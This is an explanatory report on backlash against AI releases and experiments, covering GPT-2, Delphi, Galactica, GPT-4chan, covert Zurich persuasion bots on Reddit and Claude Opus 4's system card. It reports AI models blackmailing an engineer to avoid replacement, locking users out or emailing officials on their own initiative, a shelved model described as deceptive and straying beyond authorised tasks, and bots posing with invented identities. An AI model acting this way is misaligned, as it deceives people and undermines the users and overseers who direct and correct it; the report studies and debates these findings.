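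One question was whether research institutions should practise "pre-publication review", meaning serious and informed discussion of the ethics of publishing work that might do harm. Of the respondents, 59% agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). The other 41% could have disagreed, been neutral or been undecided. People who knew more about AI safety, or thought it more important, were more likely to agree. Agreement was not an endorsement of what OpenAI did, since a lab can hold such a discussion and then publish everything.

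In the survey, 84% of respondents said researchers must always share a broad description of their methods, which OpenAI had published, but only 22% said they must always share the trained model, which OpenAI had withheld. Each person saw three of seven items, so only about 225 people answered each question. Even so, most of the field does not seem to have had a firm rule that OpenAI broke by withholding the model. Academics' answers did not differ significantly from those of people in industry.

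The respondents also trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft more than most of the other companies on the list. The ridicule had not ruined OpenAI's reputation, but its standing may have fallen, as Zhang and colleagues have no figures from before the outcry.

### From staged release to rented access

OpenAI's next language model, GPT-3, had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. In June 2020, the company made it available only through an application programming interface (API). Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and got the model's reply, but they could not download the weights. Under staged release, a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, whereas the API let OpenAI cut off a customer who misused GPT-3. OpenAI could also charge for every use. In March 2019, a month after it announced GPT-2, the company had said that it would become a hybrid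 of a non-profit and a business with capped profits.

In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper lists staged release as a tactic that some still recommended.

EFF doubted in 2019 that a single organisation could judge its own work objectively. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, proposed a remedy, a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets early access to a model. If the lab decides, auditors may fear losing their access when they publish something unflattering. OpenAI controlled its partners' access in 2019, but nothing suggests that this influenced their findings, and the Middlebury results were not flattering.

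### A model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Most people learned of these faults from news of the decision, so an outcry over the model cannot have caused the decision.

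The reaction also differed from 2019, at least among the academics in *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, a set of comments that the Science Media Centre, a British press office, collected for journalists. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said OpenAI was right to withhold the model, and compared it to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. None of them called the decision a stunt, although Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield said that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see".

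Concern about who decides remained. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the move but wanted independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend on a company's voluntary process. Baronchelli added that the public still could not tell how likely the model was to cause harm, a complaint similar to EFF's about GPT-2. These comments came from a few invited experts and are not a sample of opinion on social media. GPT-6.1 Astra's reported faults were also more concrete than the misuse that OpenAI had feared in 2019.

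### Ridicule, money and safety policy

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 weights after nine months, when rival copies were already in circulation, and then withheld the weights of GPT-3, so ridicule did not decide how labs release models. Critics did influence some details, probably including how soon OpenAI gave outside researchers access to the larger versions of GPT-2.

Commercial interest and safety policy are hard to tell apart because both are reasons to offer a model through an API, which lets a company earn money from the model and stop misuse. Shelving a finished model is better evidence of safety policy because the company gives up income, at least for a while. Even then the motives overlap, since an agent that deceives its users is both dangerous and a bad product.

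## Three language-model demonstrations: Delphi, Galactica and GPT-4chan

People ridiculed OpenAI for holding back a language model, but developers who showed theirs to the public could fare worse. In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi, a model that judged right and wrong, on a public website, and rewrote its paper after people mocked the model's answers. Later, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher let a model called GPT-4chan post on an abusive internet forum and refused to apologise. In November 2022 Meta launched a demo of Galactica, which wrote scientific text, and took it down within three days.

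### How Delphi learned right from wrong

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) introduced Delphi in an October preprint, *Delphi: Towards Machine Ethics and Norms*. They combined five existing datasets into a "moral textbook" of 1.7 million judgements called the Commonsense Norm Bank. About 87% came from one dataset, Social Chemistry, for which paid online workers wrote rules such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am" about everyday situations. The situations came from sources such as the advice column Dear Abby and the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?".

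The figure of 1.7 million overstates how many separate judgements people made. Social Chemistry contains 292,000 rules, and Jiang and colleagues turned them into about 1.45 million examples, or five per rule, by adding context, rephrasing statements as questions and varying the grammar.

They then trained a language model with 11 billion parameters on these examples. Delphi labelled each situation good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and added a short comment such as "it's rude". Paid workers found 92.1% of its comments plausible, the only score given in the abstract, compared with 83.9% for GPT-3 after careful prompting. But those test questions came from the same pool as the training data, which favoured Delphi. On 2,160 harder questions, Delphi scored 80.6% and GPT-3 scored 75.8%, which cut Delphi's lead from 8.2 points to 4.8.

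### Potatoes, presents and genocide

The team put Delphi on a website where anyone could type in a situation. Visitors soon found that it would endorse racist, sexist and genocidal statements, and the examples spread on social media. In the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan write that when they asked about spending on children's Christmas presents, Delphi approved of $15, $15,000 and $15 million but called $15 billion wasteful. It also labelled mashing potatoes violently to feed one's children immoral.

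Within days the team added a disclaimer, and soon after, a terms page with three checkboxes. By version 1.0.4, Delphi no longer gave some of its silliest answers. In a blog post, the researchers admitted mistakes and said they had not expected people to try so hard to trip Delphi up. Allen and Karlan had little sympathy, because Microsoft had already had to withdraw its chatbot Tay within 24 hours over racist and sexist tweets.

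Jiang and colleagues had already warned near the end of the preprint that the model and demo were for research only and not for moral advice. The backlash led them to put that warning where visitors to the website would see it.

### Is a prediction a verdict?

*A Word on Machine Ethics*, which Zeerak Talat and colleagues posted in November 2021, challenged Delphi's premise. Jiang and colleagues had called Delphi descriptive, meaning that it captures what people think is right and does not prescribe what is right. Talat and colleagues replied that a system prescribes when it judges a new situation. Delphi said that pregnant women shouldn't drink coffee, for example, whereas the American obstetricians' college accepts moderate amounts. The Delphi preprint even listed "Judge" as the last of four stages in any machine ethics system. A description of people's morals can also include their disagreements,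 whereas a single verdict can reflect only one side.

When Jiang and colleagues revised the preprint in 2022, they added a section answering common objections. They compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, which reports moral opinions around the world without endorsing them. They also called the argument about disagreement "philosophically mistaken", since moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles.

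The comparison with the survey is weak because Delphi answers "you shouldn't" without showing, as a survey would, how many people disagree. The revision leaves expressing uncertainty, or a spread of opinions, to future work. The second reply is philosophically stronger, but it defends a procedure that, as the researchers admitted, Delphi does not carry out.

### Three versions of one paper

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) published the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* more than three years after the first preprint.

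| | Preprint, 2021 | Revision, 2022 | Journal article, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | *Delphi: Towards Machine Ethics and Norms* | *Can Machines Learn Morality? The Delphi Experiment* | *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* |
| Whose morality | "people's ethical judgments", mainly from the English-speaking United States | "people's morality and ethics", with the same limit | "US participants", mostly educated and white |
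| Use in the world | A "promising outlook" for deployment | Could support other AI systems; should not advise people | "certainly is not ready" to guide everyday decisions |
| Fairness | Steady answers across groups are "evidence of fair treatment", despite some biases | Fails 1.3% of a human-rights test; a retrained model does better | Same test, plus a second system with built-in moral rules |

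Much of the change in the revised Delphi paper is reframing, and the backlash caused a good part of it, since the revision responds to Talat and colleagues by name. Allen and Karlan had complained that the preprint borrowed the terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" without crediting two decades of work on machine morality. The revision discusses both terms at length and cites Allen's book on the subject. Regina Rini, a philosopher at York University in Toronto, also joined the team.

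The narrowing to "US participants" is harder to attribute to the outcry. In 2022, the team still described its data as representative of "people's morality and ethics". The journal received the manuscript in December 2023 and accepted it a year later, and the article's remarks on who the workers were read like replies to a referee ("We also agree that...").

The team also changed the model itself. It took 78,131 questions that visitors had typed into the demo, many of them about race, gender or other identities, and paid workers to correct Delphi's answers. It then retrained the model on the corrected answers, and the new version, Delphi+, had an error rate of 0.7% on the human-rights test, down from 1.3%. Collecting feedback had been a stated purpose of the website, so the team might have done some of this without the backlash, but people trying to embarrass Delphi probably supplied many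 of the most useful questions.

The second system, described in the journal article, checks Delphi's judgements against rules such as "do not kill". It did 3.7% better on morally extreme questions from the demo but 2% worse on ordinary ones. Other researchers also kept building on the original Delphi, for example to steer software agents away from harmful actions in text-based games.

### Three days of Galactica

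Meta trained Galactica on scientific text, including 48 million papers, and opened a public demo on 15 November 2022. *Galactica* (2022) reported that the largest version, with 120 billion parameters, solved 20.4% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, compared with 8.8% for a Google model more than four times its size. Galactica could also work with chemical formulas and protein sequences. Meta advertised that it could "summarize academic papers, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles" and more.

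Users posted examples of Galactica making things up. It invented papers, sometimes under the names of real scientists, and wrote an encyclopedia article about the history of bears in space, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta's latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022). Experts called the output "statistical nonsense" and warned of an era of "deep scientific fakes", according to AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science*. A false claim about a protein, with a plausible reference attached, could do more harm than the bears article because it could mislead a reader who doesn't know the field.

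Meta took the Galactica demo down on 17 November. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had clashed with Timnit Gebru over PULSE, tweeted, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" In a statement quoted in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), the team called the demo's removal a pause and said that researchers could still get the models.

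Given the dates, the criticism almost certainly caused Galactica's takedown. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, gave much the same reason a year later in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), saying that Meta had not wanted people to be misled into using the model.

Pineau also called the launch "low-key" and said that nobody had meant the model to write people's papers. That is hard to reconcile with LeCun's tweet at the time, in which he told people to type in some text and get a paper with references and formulas. *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism* (2022), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes the tweet.

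Ross Taylor, who led the team, was franker in a comment that the programmer Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog. He wrote that eight people had built Galactica, roughly a tenth of the usual number, and that they were overstretched. They released a base model, which continues a text and has not been trained to follow instructions, "without checks". They had put four disclaimers about false output on the demo and assumed that readers would make allowances, but Taylor conceded that "we should have known better".

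### Did the critics make Meta cautious?

ChatGPT appeared on 30 November, 13 days after Galactica's demo went offline. It also made things up, but within two months it had about 100 million users. LeCun has never accepted this difference in treatment. *Who Killed Galactica* (Naik, 2024) reports that in 2024 he was still blaming three critics, Gary Marcus, Grady Booch and Michael Black, for killing Galactica. He added that language models had not destroyed scientific publishing, although the critics had predicted they would. If fear of another outcry kept Meta from releasing useful models, that would be a chilling effect.

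The best evidence that the backlash against Galactica affected later releases comes from LeCun. Meta released LLaMA, its next major language model, on 24 February 2023, but researchers had to fill in a form to get the weights. Asked why, LeCun replied that the last time Meta had made a model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face". Pineau told VentureBeat that the lessons of Galactica had gone into the next models, though she meant managing a release better and writing a guide to responsible use, both of which sound like good practice. Fortune (2023) had reported in January that Meta was saying little about generative AI, and called this "no coincidence" after the bad press.

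Fortune also cited BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that drew ridicule in the summer of 2022 for being sometimes incoherent and sometimes offensive. Meta's legal and policy teams were another source of caution. According to The New York Times (2023), they resisted early in 2023 when the company's Paris researchers asked to release a nearly finished model called Genesis as open source. Lawyers at a company that size would probably have objected even without Galactica, though the recent embarrassment must have helped their case. Fast Company Middle East reported that Google and Meta had for years matched OpenAI's technical ability but were much less willing to take risks.

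Meta's caution after the Galactica backlash did not last, and it released LLaMA 99 days after closing the demo. Researchers had to request the weights through a form, which, like the staged release of GPT-2, was meant to limit who held them. This failed within a week, when somebody posted a download link on 4chan. In July 2023 Meta made Llama 2 free for both research and commercial use. Outside researchers probably lost a few months of easy access because of the backlash, but it did not stop Meta from building or releasing models.

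The closure is also unlikely to be why Meta lost the race with ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched less than two weeks later. Taylor's comment suggests a smaller loss, because the closure stopped his team from collecting scientists' questions, which it had wanted to use to train the model to follow instructions.

Critics were harder on Galactica than on ChatGPT, although Pineau said Galactica made up less than other models because its training data was scientific. If she was right, the criticism looks selective, but the companies had made different promises. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that ChatGPT could write plausible nonsense, while Meta offered Galactica to scientists as a tool for writing science, where invented references are especially damaging.

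### A bot on 4chan

Kilcher, who was also chief technology officer of DeepJudge, trained GPT-4chan on more than three million threads from "Politically Incorrect", a 4chan board known for racist and conspiratorial posts. He probably used the public dataset of 3.3 million threads and 134.5 million posts that Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) released in *Raiders of the Lost Kek* to help researchers study the board.

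In 2022 Kilcher let the model post on the same board without disclosing that it was a bot. It posted over 15,000 times in one day, according to JURIST's *GPT-4chan and the Rule of Law* (2025), and more than 30,000 times in all. The users who replied to it had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Kilcher was acting on his own, so no ethics board had to approve it.

Kilcher also uploaded GPT-4chan to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Fortune (2022) reported that people had downloaded it more than 1,000 times before the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, cut off access. Delangue called the posting on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said his company would probably have tried to talk Kilcher out of it. Other people had already made copies, so the model remained in circulation, a case of displacement.

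Two weeks later, on 21 June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated a statement titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". By 5 July, 360 people had signed it. They accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as detecting it, but they objected to the deployment, which they said "undermines the responsible practice of AI science" and deserved censure.

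Several signatories were involved in the other two cases. Talat signed, and so did Oren Etzioni, who co-wrote the Delphi paper and ran the Allen Institute. Pineau signed five months before Meta launched Galactica. Papasavva and Zannettou, who had published the 4chan dataset, also signed.

Kilcher described the episode as "a prank and light-hearted trolling", according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*. Before the letter, he had said that he twice asked a critic for "an actual, concrete instance" of harm and got no answer. The question was fair but hard to answer on a board already full of such posts. His own setup also made harm difficult to trace, since nobody on the board knew which posts to look at. The signatories objected to the deception and the example it set, so their case did not depend on an identifiable victim.

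Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* said that a mass letter against a single independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". The numbers were lopsided, but the letter asked for no punishment beyond public disapproval and had no visible practical effect on Kilcher. The bot had stopped posting and Hugging Face had restricted the model before anyone signed. The letter was also meant to establish a norm for releasing such models, which it said the field lacked, but there is no evidence either way on whether it deterred anyone else.

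### Why the responses differed

The Delphi team worked at a research institute and a university, where careers depend on publications. Its paper still had to pass peer review, and answering critics was a way to improve its chances. Meta's managers had the company's reputation to protect and little to lose by closing a demo that earned no money. Kilcher made videos for an audience that enjoyed the prank, and he didn't need a journal or the approval of the professors who signed the letter. Nobody has reported that DeepJudge put any pressure on him.

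The response to criticism also depended on who controlled the files. The Allen Institute ran Delphi on its own website, so it could change the answers and show users terms of use first. Meta controlled the Galactica demo but had already released the model's weights. Kilcher relied on Hugging Face to host GPT-4chan, so the only concrete restriction on the model was that company's decision.

Three cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, especially since the complaints also differed. Jiang and colleagues could rewrite a claim about machine morality, and Meta could switch off a misleading tool. Kilcher's critics objected to posts already on the board, and he could only apologize for those.

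## The Zurich persuasion experiment on Reddit, 2025

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used bots to argue with people on Reddit who did not know they were talking to bots. Critics had raised a similar objection to Yannic Kilcher's bot on 4chan. Unlike Kilcher, whose bot was a prank, the Zurich researchers wanted to publish a paper. They dropped that plan within three days of a public outcry.

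### How the bots worked

The forum r/changemyview has nearly four million members. A user posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the user awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments.

In an unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers described how they assigned each post at random to one of three treatments:

- **Generic:** language models saw only the post.
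- **Personalised:** the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community style:** a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the reply.

The software wrote 16 replies to each post, and a model picked a winner in a knockout tournament. The winning reply was posted after a delay, usually about 15 minutes. A researcher read each comment to check that it was harmless.

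The bots invented identities and personal experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, one that argued against the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. In 43%, the bot claimed some identity, job or experience of its own.

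The instructions for guessing users' traits falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported. The instructions also told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy.

The researchers told users that they had started with 34 accounts, but that 21 were soon "shadow-banned", so nobody else could see their posts (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, Washington Post). The other 13 kept posting. The moderators counted about 1,700 comments, while The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783. The researchers' draft covers only 1,061 posts, perhaps because they wrote it while the experiment was still running.

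### Six times better than people?

| Who wrote the comment | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community style | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The researchers reported that the AI changed users' minds at three to six times the human rate, and the press repeated the claim. But the researchers had excluded every post that was later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. If users who had not changed their minds were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's reported rates are too high.

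A worst case shows how much this could matter. If the three groups were about the same size, the 478 comments earned about 70 deltas. Suppose that the 583 discarded posts produced none at all. The AI's rate would then be

70 / 1,061 ≈ 6.6%,

which is still more than twice the human rate. Deleted posts alone therefore cannot explain the gap.

The human rate is also easy to beat, since it includes careless replies. The researchers made a better comparison with users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year, and the personalised bots' average would have ranked above 99% of them. Even so, a delta is a public gesture by someone who came to hear counter-arguments, and it doesn't show that the person still held the new view a week later.

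Personalisation was the most invasive part of the study, but it raised the persuasion rate by only 1.2 percentage points over the generic replies, far too little to distinguish from chance in a sample this small.

The researchers also emphasized that users never suspected the accounts, and warned that AI bots could "seamlessly blend" into online communities. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live, for *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that the company's software had identified most of the accounts before anyone disclosed the experiment.

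### Six weeks in private, three days in public

The university had known of the plan since April 2024, when its ethics committee for the arts and social sciences reviewed the project and called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers broke the forum's rules. They also wrote in the draft that the committee had "approved" the study, which overstated its opinion.

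On 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, the researchers told the forum's moderators about it and asked to debrief the users. They apologised for breaking the rule against AI comments, but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it. The moderators wanted a proper apology and a promise not to publish. A moderator told The Atlantic that the researchers refused both (*The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen*, 2025).

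The moderators then complained to the university. In its reply, quoted in part in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university said it had investigated and given the principal investigator a formal warning. It said it could not block publication and did not think it should, because the project "yields important insights" and the risks were minimal.

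On Saturday 26 April the moderators told the forum's users what they knew about the experiment, but withheld the researchers' names. Their post drew about 1,500 comments. Casey Fiesler, who had studied the reaction to Facebook's emotion experiment, wrote on Bluesky that this was one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. On Monday evening Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, announced that the company was preparing "formal legal demands" against the university and the team.

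By Tuesday the university had told reporters that the researchers had decided "on their own accord" not to publish. It added that the ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. By Wednesday the researchers had closed public access to the draft. They later offered users a "full and deeply felt apology" and promised never to use the data again.

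### What made the researchers give up

The formal warning resulted from a private complaint rather than public anger, since the moderators' first post already mentioned it. The complaint may also explain why the university promised stricter review, which it announced after the outcry but attributed only to "these events".

For nearly six weeks, the researchers refused a request not to publish, but they agreed three days after the moderators went public. Reddit threatened legal action during those three days, so it is unclear from the timing whether the threat or users' anger changed their minds. Reddit made the threat in response to the moderators' post, though it might have done so even if nobody had complained.

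Fear probably played a part too. One of the researchers wrote to Giovanni Spitale, a Zurich scholar who studies AI and disinformation, about receiving "dozens of death threats", and asked him to keep their name secret to protect their family. Journal articles normally name their authors, so publishing would have meant giving up that anonymity.

The university gradually distanced itself from the project. It first defended the value of the work. After the outcry, it stressed that its committee only gives advice and that the researchers were responsible. It then told Swissinfo, for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and that nobody at the university was working on the project when it ran. This is hard to reconcile with the formal warning to the principal investigator, unless that person was not the lead researcher.

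### Was it right to bury the result?

The case for publishing is that the users had already been deceived. Withholding the paper could not undo that, and it deprived the public of a rare measurement of AI persuasion outside the laboratory. The Atlantic's reporter, who had little sympathy for the researchers, called the loss "its own sort of shame".

The result kept circulating after the decision not to publish. Retraction Watch put its own copy of the draft online, and in August the Swiss research magazine Horizons was still reporting that the AI had been three to six times more successful than people. But the decision prevented scrutiny by referees, who would surely have asked about the 583 discarded posts, and by other researchers, who could have asked for the data. A study in *Science*, in which believers in conspiracy theories discussed them with a chatbot, shows the value of such checks,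 which nobody can make on the Zurich figures. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the researchers later reported discrepancies in their analysis to the journal and supplied the raw data with new results, which closely matched the old ones.

The moderators replied to the university that publication "would dramatically encourage further intrusion by researchers" and leave communities more exposed to experiments without consent. Publications help academics get jobs and grants, so blocking the paper removes most of the reason to break the rules. The formal warning looks weak by comparison, particularly for someone who may already have left the university.

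I think the moderators may have the better argument, but much depends on how often researchers face this temptation.

Online backlash matters most as a deterrent when a covert study takes few resources to run and is hard to detect. The Zurich experiment needed only a few accounts and some software.

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, took a middle position in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She would accept a study without prior consent if the risks were no greater than those of daily life, no other method could answer the question, and the knowledge was valuable enough to justify the study. The researchers would also have to tell participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data. If the community had its own guardians, as a school does, the researchers would need their permission first. The Zurich team never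 asked the moderators, who said they would have refused. Hurst admitted that, as a reviewer, she might not have foreseen a bot posing as a trauma therapist.

The moderators were not hostile to research. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without deceiving users.

### Inquiries, guidance and reuse

In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research called the experiment unethical and asked ethics boards, journals and referees to be more vigilant. It also published a list of existing guidance on research with online communities. The Coalition worried about a chilling effect, because companies had used earlier scandals, including Facebook's, as an excuse to restrict outside researchers while continuing to experiment on their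 own users.

Reddit refined its tools for detecting fake accounts and, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025), increased its efforts to verify that users are human. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of users but had not opened a formal investigation when she spoke to Swissinfo. Neither the university's inquiry nor Reddit's legal demands appear to have produced a public outcome by late 2026.

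Other researchers have used the bots' comments, though not the original team's data. Jaidka and Ahmed argued that ignoring such episodes does not reduce the risk, since persuasive AI is already in use. They found that 75% of the bots' comments appealed to outside sources such as studies or laws, and that the bots did this much more often than the forum's human users. But the released archive does not show which model or treatment produced each comment, so they could not check whether personalisation worked. Their study needed no ethics review because it analysed only public, machine-written text.

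### Persuasion studies with recruited participants

The Zurich researchers defended their secrecy by arguing that people who know they are in an experiment behave differently from people facing a real propagandist. Later studies used recruited participants and still answered much of the question of how persuasive AI can be.

*AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) describes two large studies in *Science* and *Nature*, which found that chatbots persuade more by supplying many facts, some of them invented, than by tailoring arguments to the person. Personalisation also brought only a tiny gain in the Zurich draft. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the humans had prepared and could win £1,000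 bonuses. It also raised nearly three times as much real money for charity as the canvassers did.

Studies can involve some deception even when participants consent to take part. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, participants agreed to take part, and the researchers then told some of them that their chatbot was a person and slowed its replies to make this believable.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) is the closest substitute for the Reddit experiment. Kalla gave some of the 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes/no question. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved other participants' views by 0.36 standard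 deviations, or 21 points.

Kalla's result doesn't contradict the Zurich figures, because users of r/changemyview ask strangers to argue with them, which makes the forum more like the open conversation. But the result does limit what anyone can conclude from those figures about propaganda aimed at people who haven't asked for a debate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise found strong evidence of AI persuasion in studies but none in the wider world, which makes field experiments more valuable than they were in 2025.

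Some researchers have continued to test bots on live platforms, but openly. For *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025), a team posted AI-written comments under YouTube videos about diet culture and the "manosphere", from an account whose profile described it as an AI. The people who replied had not agreed to take part in a study either, but they could find out from the profile that they were talking to an AI. YouTube removed many of the first comments, possibly because they contained links or a statement that a bot had written them. Some viewers debated or agreed with the bot, while one answered "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and stopped replying.

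## Safety findings and missing safety reports, 2025 and 2026

The Zurich researchers angered people by hiding an experiment. In the same year, critics attacked Google and xAI for releasing AI models without describing their safety tests, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for describing its tests in detail. Companies usually describe these tests in a model card, also called a system card, like the one the PULSE team wrote. If publishing a frank card hurts a company more than publishing none, backlash gives companies a reason not to disclose what they find.

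### What Claude did in the tests

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a system card of about 120 pages, including a short section on what it called high-agency behaviour. Testers put the model in invented situations where its user was doing something seriously wrong. They let it run commands on a computer, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told it something like "take initiative". Anthropic reported that Claude frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement. In one test, a simulated drug company planned to hide serious side effects from regulators. Claude, whose instructions included "follow your conscience", emailed a summary of the fraud to federal officials before the simulated user could step in.

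Anthropic warned that Claude could misfire if it had incomplete or misleading information, and advised users to be careful with such instructions. It also said the behaviour was not new. In 414 automated test conversations per model, a classifier found surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for in 58 conversations with Opus 4 and 45 with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The gap is about three percentage points with a standard error of 2.3, so it could easily be due to chance, though Anthropic added that Opus 4's actions were often more extreme.

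The card also reported that Claude blackmailed an engineer in 84% of runs in one version of a test where blackmail was its only way to avoid being replaced. It quoted Apollo Research, an outside testing group, which had advised against deploying an early version of the model at all.

### A post that lost its context

Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, summarised the card in a thread on X. He first warned people to be careful about telling Claude to "be bold" when it had access to real-world tools. In his next post, he left out that condition and wrote that if Claude thought a user was doing something "egregiously immoral", it would contact the press or regulators, or try to lock the user out.

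Read on its own, the post seemed to describe what Claude might do to any customer. VentureBeat called the behaviour a "feature" and later corrected the word. Ben Hyak, a co-founder of the software company Raindrop AI, wrote that he would never give the model access to his computer. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, collected the reactions in *Claude 4 You*. In a post that got 1.1 million views before he deleted it, Austen Allred, who runs a coding school, asked whether Anthropic's staff had lost their minds. One user said he would have fired Bowman, and another wanted the company shut down.

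Bowman deleted his post and replaced it with a version that mentioned the unusual instructions and the access to tools. He added that the behaviour "isn't a new Claude feature and it's not possible in normal usage". The backlash plainly caused this reframing. But the correction went a little too far, because developers can write their own system prompts and give Claude their own tools. Anthropic's advice to users would also have been pointless if only its testers could trigger the behaviour.

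Some of the critics misunderstood the result but also had a serious objection, that language models make mistakes and a false report to the police could do great harm. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, defended Anthropic for reporting the result but argued that an AI should never report its users on its own initiative, because states could use such systems to control people. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander took the other side, asking whether, if AI is going to replace employees, we want workers who would never blow the whistle, however illegal their orders.

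### The other companies' models

Theo Browne, a developer and YouTuber, bet that he could get a rival's model to behave the same way. He did it in 15 minutes with OpenAI's o4-mini, then repeated it with xAI's Grok 3 mini. A benchmark called SnitchBench soon compared many models. According to Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out*, the programmer Simon Willison tried the experiment himself and concluded that "they pretty much all will" report fraud if they have an email tool.

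The backlash fell on the company that reported the behaviour and spared others whose models shared it. One user who gave up on Claude admitted that OpenAI might be doing the same, but wrote, "I only KNOW about Anthropic." The outcry did produce some useful research, since few people would otherwise have tested so many models for the behaviour so quickly.

### Does punishing candour teach labs to hide results?

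Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, predicted that "now more labs will hide results". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades and rarely defends AI companies, argued in more detail that Anthropic had voluntarily looked for problems and reported them, so criticism would teach it to do less of both. He said that criticising OpenAI for not finding or reporting the same thing would teach OpenAI to look harder. He thought it fair to criticise a company over results it could not suppress, such as those of a government-appointed tester. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, raised the same worry about other companies, but pointed out that OpenAI and Google were already late with some of their reports.

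Anthropic kept publishing safety findings. Within two months it published a study in which most leading models, including those of OpenAI and Google, resorted to unethical means such as blackmail in tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, from November, corrected an earlier statement about its training data. The data had included the public test questions of a well-known benchmark, though not those used for the reported score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 still assessed the risk of serious misalignment. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic admitted that some answers in conversations about reducing harm were more detailed than desirable. These admissions are milder than the blackmail finding, either because the models had improved or because Anthropic was wording its findings more carefully.

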